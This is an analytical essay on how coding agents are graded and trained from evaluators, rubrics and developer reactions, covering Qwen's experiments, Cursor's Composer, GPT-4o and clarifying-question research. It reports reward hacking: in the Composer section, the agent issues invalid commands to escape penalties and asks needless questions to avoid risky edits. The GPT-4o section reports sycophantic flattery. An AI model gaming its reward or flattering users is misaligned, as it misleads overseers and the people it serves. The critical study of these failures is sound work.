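When an agent writes a complete project from a description, there are hundreds of possible checks. For these tasks, the Qwen team used an agent as the evaluator. The evaluator turns the specification into a checklist, inspects and runs the code, and gives an overall score and the share of checklist items passed.

To test the evaluator, the team used 104 projects that already had test suites, with up to four generated versions of each. The main measure was how often the version that the evaluator scored highest also had the best test result. An early prompt achieved 57.9%. Each revision addressed a mistake that human reviewers would recognise:

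- The evaluator read code without running it, or wrote only trivial tests.
- It tested functions separately and missed that the program as a whole didn't start.
- It repaired the code before grading it, ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or excused failures.
- It read so much of the project that it lost track of the relevant parts.

The fourth version of the prompt reached 67.4%, but a fifth version with even more rules reached only 59.6%. With the fourth prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 70.4%.

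The absolute scores are less reassuring. An overall score of 8 or more was meant to indicate passing quality, but with every evaluator model, programs that reached this threshold averaged only about 0.6 out of 1 on the tests. Either the evaluator was too lenient or the tests required details that the specification left open. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it uses the tests as ground truth. For the same reason, it can't show whether the evaluator detects requirements that the tests miss, which would be the main reason to use an evaluator.

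The team also trained a model on programs that a stronger model had written, with and without the evaluator's selection:

| Training examples | Number | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 11.41 |
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Evaluator's score of 8 or more | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All examples after basic filtering | 19,050 | 24.75 |

With equal amounts of data, training on the evaluator's selection scored 1.91 points higher than training on a random one, but training on all the data scored higher still. Most of the improvement therefore came from having good examples at all. The 1.91-point difference is also hard to distinguish from ordinary variation during training. The run with all the data scored 23.14, 21.15 and 24.75 at successive checkpoints, and the run with the evaluator's selection scored lower than the random one at the first checkpoint. The models were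 trained to imitate examples, so these experiments don't show what would happen if a policy were trained to optimise the evaluator's score directly.

### Scalable, faithful and robust

The Qwen team compares verifiers on three properties. A verifier is scalable if it can produce enough scores for training at a reasonable price, faithful if its scores reflect what the user wants, and robust if they remain reliable when a policy optimises against them. According to the team, most existing verifiers have only two of the three. Results from the team's own experiments and from Wen and colleagues complicate each of its ratings:

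| Verifier | The team's assessment | A result that complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Scalable and relatively robust, but cover little of what the user wants | 28.57% of attempts passed with a detected shortcut when training had no monitor |
| Model judges | Scalable and faithful, but open to exploitation | The rubric judges agreed with people on 34% to 41% of single comparisons |
| Expert review | Faithful and robust, but not scalable | Time-limited evaluators approved 47.9% of wrong programs after training |

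The last row suggests that people's robustness depends on how much time and information they have. It isn't a direct refutation, because students with ten minutes aren't the experts the team has in mind. But even METR's experienced maintainers often disagreed with their own projects' merge decisions.

"Faithful" can also refer either to how much of what a user wants is covered or to how accurate the verdicts are. A judge can consider layout, clarity and ease of use, so it covers more of what a user wants than a test does, but its individual verdicts aren't necessarily accurate. Tests give a dependable answer, but only to a narrow question.

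Combining verifiers therefore makes sense, but the order matters. Suppose a laboratory adds a judge's score, from 0 to 2, to a test result of 0 or 1. A polished checkout that fails its tests could score 1.8, while a plain one that passes scores 1.4. Masud and colleagues recommend using preference scores for secondary qualities and, where possible, only after the code has passed its tests. The failing checkout would then score 0. This doesn't correct an unfair test, however, because the judge never sees a good solution that fails it.

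Masud and colleagues also note that learned evaluators can drift when the underlying model changes. A laboratory that replaces its judge halfway through training may change what the model is being trained to do, as well as how accurately its work is graded.

### Who writes the checklist

A rubric can include any requirement that its author knows and its judge can check. If the author asks the shop owner how many retries she wants, her limit of three can become a rubric item. If a model writes the rubric from only her one-sentence request, any limit it includes will be a guess. In the Qwen team's interactive judge, software generates the criteria from the request and the page, so the rubric will mostly contain expectations common to many pages, plus any requirements the user stated.

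A rubric can include an item requiring a single charge if its author has read the logs or knows how payment systems fail. The judge then also needs a way to simulate a lost response and count the charges. Even so, the item may have little influence. In a rubric with 26 equally weighted items, charging customers twice would lower a module's score by about 4%, the same as a badly aligned button. The interactive judge divides its criteria into critical points and details, which helps only if the double charge is listed as a critical point.

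A rubric author who prescribes the wording of the message to customers makes a decision that belongs to the owner. Paid raters also make that decision when they choose between two versions, but the owner can't see their choices in the reward model's scores. With a written rubric, she can see the decision and change it.

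## Training experiments that use developers' reactions and answers

Some companies now train models on the judgments of developers who use a coding agent at work, taken from replies such as "no, revert it" or from whether they keep the agent's edits. These developers judge the code for themselves, while paid raters and rubric authors judge it on someone else's behalf. Other researchers train models to ask about missing requirements before writing any code, with a language model playing the developer.

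### Labelling half a million rounds

The Qwen team used records of senior software engineers at its own company working with a coding assistant. *The Verification Horizon* reports 125,528 sessions with 535,737 rounds, where a round is one user message and the assistant's full response. Half of the sessions ended within three rounds.

A language model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, read each session and labelled what each of the engineers' messages expressed about the previous response. The engineers themselves gave no scores. The model had to cite the words it relied on and choose "neutral" when in doubt. Excluding opening requests, which have no previous response to react to, 76.6% of the messages were neutral, 20.0% were negative (roughly 82,000) and 3.5% were positive (roughly 14,000). Satisfied developers usually move on to the next task without praising the assistant.

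The model also gave a main reason for each negative reaction:

| Reason | Share of negative reactions | Example from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty execution | 56.6% | "The height is still not restricted" |
| Misunderstanding | 21.1% | "Not the button on the list, but the button text in the popup" |
| Omission | 8.9% | "Cannot edit students on the podium, cannot delete students" |
| Doing too much | 6.3% | "Revert to the previous colors" |
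| Inefficiency | 4.9% | "Option 1 is too cumbersome" |
| Poor communication | 2.1% | "Not clear enough" |

More than half of the complaints are about code that doesn't work, a problem that tests could often catch. Some of the others depend on knowledge of the project. For example, one engineer asked why the assistant had bypassed a method they had written specifically for the purpose.

### What the labels leave out

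The labelling rules treat many late requirements as neutral. In one of the team's examples, a developer asks for a login feature without saying how it should work, the assistant picks a common method, and the developer then asks for a different one. Under the rules, this reaction is neutral because the assistant didn't violate any instruction. If the shop owner saw her retry module and replied, "Three retries at most, please", her message would probably be neutral too.

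This is fair to the assistant, but all three of the team's training methods teach the model to imitate responses that got a neutral reaction. The model would therefore learn to keep writing the module without a limit, even though the owner had just corrected it.

The rules aren't entirely consistent on this point. Another rule labels "I don't want X, I want Y" negative if the assistant has already built X, so the same late preference could get either label depending on how the developer phrases it.

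Undiscovered requirements cause a different error. If a developer glances at the first line of a function that never stops running and replies, "Looks fine", the rules require a positive label, because the label records only what the user expressed. A second field records whether the user's judgement was reasonable, so that the team can exclude mistaken approvals from the positive examples. The model rated 98.9% of the judgements reasonable, but it worked from a shortened transcript that only summarised the assistant's edits and commands, so it had little chance of noticing a fault that the developer had missed. A module that charges customers twice could easily remain among the positive examples.

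The team reports that negative reactions made up 60.8% of rounds in failed sessions and 7.6% in successful ones. This shows that the labels are consistent, but it is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the same model also decided which sessions had failed. Comparing a sample of the labels with the engineers' own accounts of what they meant would be a better test of accuracy.

The last response in a session gets no reaction from the developer. These responses make up 23% of the total and often include the code that the developer went on to use. If a customer complains about a double charge a month later, the complaint never reaches the training data. A company could link bug reports to the sessions that produced the code, but this would take months and work only for bugs that somebody had traced to a particular change.

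### Three ways to learn from the labels

The Qwen team decided against training a reward model on the reactions. It argued that developers' wishes are too varied for such a model to capture, and that a stronger policy would exploit the reward model's errors, as Gao and colleagues had observed. Instead, the team trained directly on the recorded sessions in three ways.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate every recorded response, regardless of the developer's reaction. The second method also imitates every response, but gives approved ones a weight of 1.2, neutral ones 1.0 and rejected ones 0.8. Rejected responses therefore still become more likely, but by a smaller amount.

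The third method, Span-KTO, makes rejected responses less likely. It adapts an existing technique that learns from single approved or rejected outputs and doesn't need pairs to compare. For each response that drew a clear reaction, it computes:

*r* = sum over all words of log(new probability / old probability)

The old probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model from before training. If *r* is positive, the response has become more likely overall. Training then tries to increase this score:

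- approved response: σ(β(*r* − *z*))
- rejected response: σ(−β(*r* − *z*))

*z* is a running average of *r*, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the model reacts, and the team's best value was 0.01. Suppose *z* is zero and each word of a 2,000-word response has become 5% more likely. Then *r* is about 98, and the score is about 0.73 if the developer approved the response and 0.27 if they rejected it. Both scores would have been 0.5 before training. The model learns to imitate neutral responses, which don't enter this calculation.

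### Results on five benchmarks

Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks in the team's comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for plain imitation. The largest gain was on Aone-bench, a private benchmark from the same company, where the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. On OctoBench, which tests how well agents follow the instructions of the software they run in, the reweighted version scored 67.0%, close to Span-KTO's 67.4%.

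The baseline in these comparisons had trained on the same sessions without the labels, so the 13.3 points measure what the reactions added beyond the sessions themselves. Outsiders can't check the figure. Since the users and the benchmark come from one company, part of the gain could also come from familiarity with that company's habits.

The ranking of the methods also depends on tuning. Plain imitation averaged 41.8% across three public versions of SWE-bench, reweighting 44.4% and Span-KTO 47.8%. With β at 0.02 instead of 0.01, Span-KTO's average fell to 43.8%, slightly below reweighting. The team used scores on some of the same benchmarks to choose the settings and the saved version of each model. This tends to inflate the score of the method with more settings to adjust.

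Rejected responses contained a lot of useful material. When the team excluded them from imitation altogether, the average fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. A developer may reject a long piece of work because of one wrong line, but the rest still shows how to read files, run commands and edit code.

The results are good evidence that training on developers' reactions can improve ordinary programming. They are much weaker evidence about missing requirements, because the benchmarks grade mostly with tests or against explicit instructions. The team also used another model as a judge to compare how the models behaved on tasks they failed. Scores improved by 34.5% for efficiency, 26.5% for communication and 13.9% for execution errors. An agent that explains its problems clearly gives the user a better chance to supply what is missing, but the experiment didn't include a user who could reply.

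The engineers' expertise may also matter. One engineer rejected a database design and named the scheme the assistant should have used. A shop owner might only be able to say that customers are complaining, and a model trained on the engineers' corrections would have had little training in working out the cause from such a complaint.

### Accepted and rejected edits

The company behind the code editor Cursor uses a reaction that needs no language model to interpret it. Its Tab feature predicts a developer's next edit, and the developer accepts the suggestion by pressing a key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

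0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model's expected reward is therefore higher if it shows nothing whenever *p* is below 25%. It has to detect when its guess is too uncertain to be worth showing, which it can do without determining what the developer wants.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If developers typed as much as before and the 28% is a relative increase, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). In that case, the gain came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. This reward is sensible for short edits that developers can judge at a glance.

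Longer pieces of work are harder to judge. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests the new version for regressions. It can repeat this about every five hours. Jackson and colleagues argue that simulating a computer is fairly easy but simulating a user is not, so training on real users avoids a major source of error.

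In an A/B test, which compares randomly assigned versions, edits by the updated model stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Delays fell by 10.3%, which alone might have made some users happier. These changes are small, though they could add up over many updates. Reactions are only part of Composer's training. Cursor trained a later version, Composer 2.5, with 25 times as many artificially constructed tasks as Composer 2.

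### When asking becomes a way to avoid blame

Composer learned two ways to exploit its reward. In one, it deliberately issued an invalid command when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid command, so the model escaped the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures.

In the other exploit, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which looks like good behaviour. It did this because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Suppose an accepted edit earns 1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.2, so even a pointless question is the better choice. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less and less, and they changed the reward.

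Asking more questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent has become better at noticing missing requirements. For the retry module, asking about lost responses would be very useful, but asking about the file name might only delay the work. Someone has to check what the agent asks and whether the answer improves the code.

Jackson and colleagues consider real users harder to fool than a simulated environment, because people trying to get work done notice when the agent doesn't help. This is plausible for broken commands and endless questions. But Composer typically gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so it could be rewarded for writing a module that charges customers twice, long before anyone complains.

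### Flattery in GPT-4o

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, gave users' approval too much influence. The model began to flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and started to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed to sycophancy, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI says that users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers and that their feedback probably made the problem worse.

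A small change in the weights given to the main reward and users' approval can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If approval makes up a quarter of the total, the frank answer scores 0.725 and the flattering one 0.65. If it makes up half, the frank answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70.

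OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. None of the release tests measured flattery, and the automated test results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with the users. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had become part of the reward, so it could hardly reveal that people were approving of the wrong thing. Cursor's A/B test has a similar weakness, since it also counts kept edits and dissatisfied replies, though the company runs separate programming tests.

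This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings because several changes happened at once. It also concerns conversation more than code, but a coding agent could face the same incentive. The owner may prefer a response that says the checkout is finished to one that raises doubts about lost payments.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. For code, a long-term measure might be whether anyone had to repair a change within six months. This would catch more defects, but the results would arrive far too late for a training loop that updates every five hours.

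### Scoring a question

Developers' reactions come after the agent has written something. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) describes training a model to ask first. The researchers, two of whom also worked on Ambig-SWE, began by studying which missing details hurt performance most. They had GPT-5 remove particular kinds of information from issues in SWE-bench Verified and gave 700 of the shortened issues to a coding agent. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

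They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed, using Shapley values, which average an item's contribution over different combinations of the others. Details of the error, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, had the largest weight, at 0.340, followed by details of the implementation at 0.184 and the expected behaviour at 0.105. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative.

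The trained model, called CLARITI, reads an incomplete issue and writes a set of questions. Its reward is the average of four scores:

1. *Non-redundancy*: the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
2. *Diversity*: the share that don't resemble the model's other questions, including those it asked about other issues.
3. *Answerability*: the share whose answers appear in the complete issue.
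4. *Relevance*: the average weight of the information that the questions ask for.

The training program applies these checks in order, and a set of questions that fails one gets no points for the later ones. This order prevents some easy ways of scoring well. For instance, a question that the issue already answers would score perfectly on answerability, so the program removes such questions first.

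Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to ask questions, first on 3,000 worked examples and then with GRPO on 1,000 further issues. A separate, unchanged coding agent received the answers and wrote the code. The researchers didn't use the success of that code as the reward, because an agent would have had to run for up to 30 steps for every set of questions, and a pass or fail wouldn't have shown which question helped.

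### Fewer questions, similar success

GPT-5 played the user and took its answers from the complete issue. The results on 250 incomplete issues were:

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | none |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the complete issue | 41.6% | none |

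The trained model solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, but it asked 41% fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues write that it recovered 88% of the performance with the complete issue. Measured from the 22.4% that the agent achieved without asking questions, it recovered 75% of the performance lost when the issue was incomplete.

The model asked about errors in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. Only about 37% of its questions sought information that the complete issue contained, so it got roughly one useful answer per task. GPT-5 got nearly two and did no better, which supports the idea that what a model asks matters more than how many questions it asks.

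Removing parts of the reward also gives some support for the design. Without the answerability score, success fell to 24.4%, barely above the rate when no questions were asked. Without the relevance score, it was 32.0%, but that is a difference of only 12 tasks and could be due to chance.

One argument for the relevance score depends on figures that Vijayvargiya and colleagues report inconsistently. They write that issues most often lack the expected behaviour (65%) and less often lack error information (33%), which is more valuable. Their table reverses these percentages. If the table is right, the most valuable information is also the most often missing, and there is less need to steer the model away from what people commonly omit.

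The weights come from an experiment on past GitHub issues, many of them bug reports. The shop owner is asking for something new, so she has no crash to describe. Her retry limit would count as an implementation detail or as expected behaviour, and a question about it would get a lower reward than one about an error message. The model also asks all its questions before anyone has explored the code. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found it worse than GPT-5 at spotting gaps that require a deep understanding of the program, and an agent might need that understanding to suspect a double charge.

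### Learning from a longer conversation

When an agent can ask several questions in a row, it is hard to tell which of them affected the result. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent for such conversations. The agent receives a rough description of a short Python function and can exchange up to ten messages with a simulated colleague, who sees a finished version of the function and answers questions in plain language without writing code. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its function passes ten hidden tests, and 0 otherwise.

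Zhou and colleagues trained a critic to tell useful questions from useless ones, giving it the finished function as well as the conversation. It was trained on pairs of recorded conversations to predict which one had gone better. It then scored each message separately, and the agent was trained on those scores. Because the critic has access to the missing details, it can identify a question that will bring one of them out, while the agent has to learn to ask without that access.

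This method did 6 percentage points better than other multi-turn training methods, and it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to the level of the much stronger GPT-4o. However, the tasks are small functions of at most 50 lines, and a language model wrote both the functions and their tests. If a function handles an empty list in a certain way, that behavior counts as something the colleague wants, even though no person chose it.

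### When the user doesn't yet know

A clarifying question doesn't help much if the user has no answer. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user who begins with vague wishes and recognises more specific ones when the model brings them up. The tasks were writing and drawing rather than coding, but the method would suit the shop's message to customers well. The owner might know only that the message should sound reassuring, and might realise after reading a draft that it should mention the failed first attempt.

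The simulated user's wishes form a tree, with general ones at the top and more specific ones below. The user can recognise a wish only after the more general one above it. A response reveals a wish by asking about it directly or by showing something that satisfies it. Options that come close but don't match also help, because seeing what one doesn't want narrows the choice. The reward for each response is:

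reward = number of newly discovered wishes − penalty for excessive length

The penalty is never more than 1, so a long response that reveals two wishes still earns at least 1.

Kim and colleagues also tested models that they had not trained, instructing them to help users discover what they wanted. A Llama model mostly asked questions that the simulated user couldn't answer, and its discovery score on the drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. A Qwen model offered concrete options instead, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. When a requirement is undecided, showing the owner two draft messages may therefore be more useful than asking her what her customers should see.

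Training improved discovery by about 10% over the best alternatives and shortened conversations by 32%. In a study with 75 people who completed writing tasks, participants were more satisfied with the trained model and finished sooner. This is the best evidence in these experiments that the skill carries over to real users. However, the study tested writing rather than coding, and participants judged the result immediately, not after months of use as the owner of a checkout could.

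### Hidden answers and real indecision

In all three experiments, the simulated user has a complete answer from the start. The agent can't see it, but the training program can, so the reward is fully specified even though the request isn't. Each experiment handles a requirement that nobody has decided in its own way:

| Experiment | Source of the hidden answer | What happens if the agent asks about an undecided requirement |
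|---|---|---|
| *Asking What Matters* | The complete issue | The question counts as unanswerable and lowers the reward |
| *SWEET-RL* | A finished function | The simulated colleague reports what the function does |
| *DiscoverLLM* | Wishes that a model extracted from a finished work | The question earns a reward only if the finished work settled the point |

Some of what the models learn should still be useful with real people. An agent helps developers more when it asks for things they can see, doesn't ask about what they have already written, and shows examples when a question is too abstract. These habits don't require the developer to have a complete answer in mind.

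Other habits could do harm. A model trained like CLARITI learns to avoid questions that the complete issue doesn't answer. Its training doesn't reward it for telling the shop owner that she still has to decide what customers should see, and the coding agent may then choose for her. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, every question about the function has an answer, so the agent never practises responding to a user who hasn't thought about what it asks.

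A person who hasn't decided is also easier to influence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may form their wishes during the conversation, which gives the model more power over the outcome. If an agent shows the owner two messages and both hide the failed payment, she may never consider telling customers about it. The simulated users never change their minds once they have discovered a wish, and assistance games also assume a fixed goal.

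A direct test would need people with real projects and decisions still to make. Researchers could randomly assign each person an agent with or without this training, then list the choices in each finished program. They could ask the owners which of those choices they had knowingly made and, after some weeks of use, whether they would still make them. Nobody would have to define the right choices in advance, such as the right message to customers.
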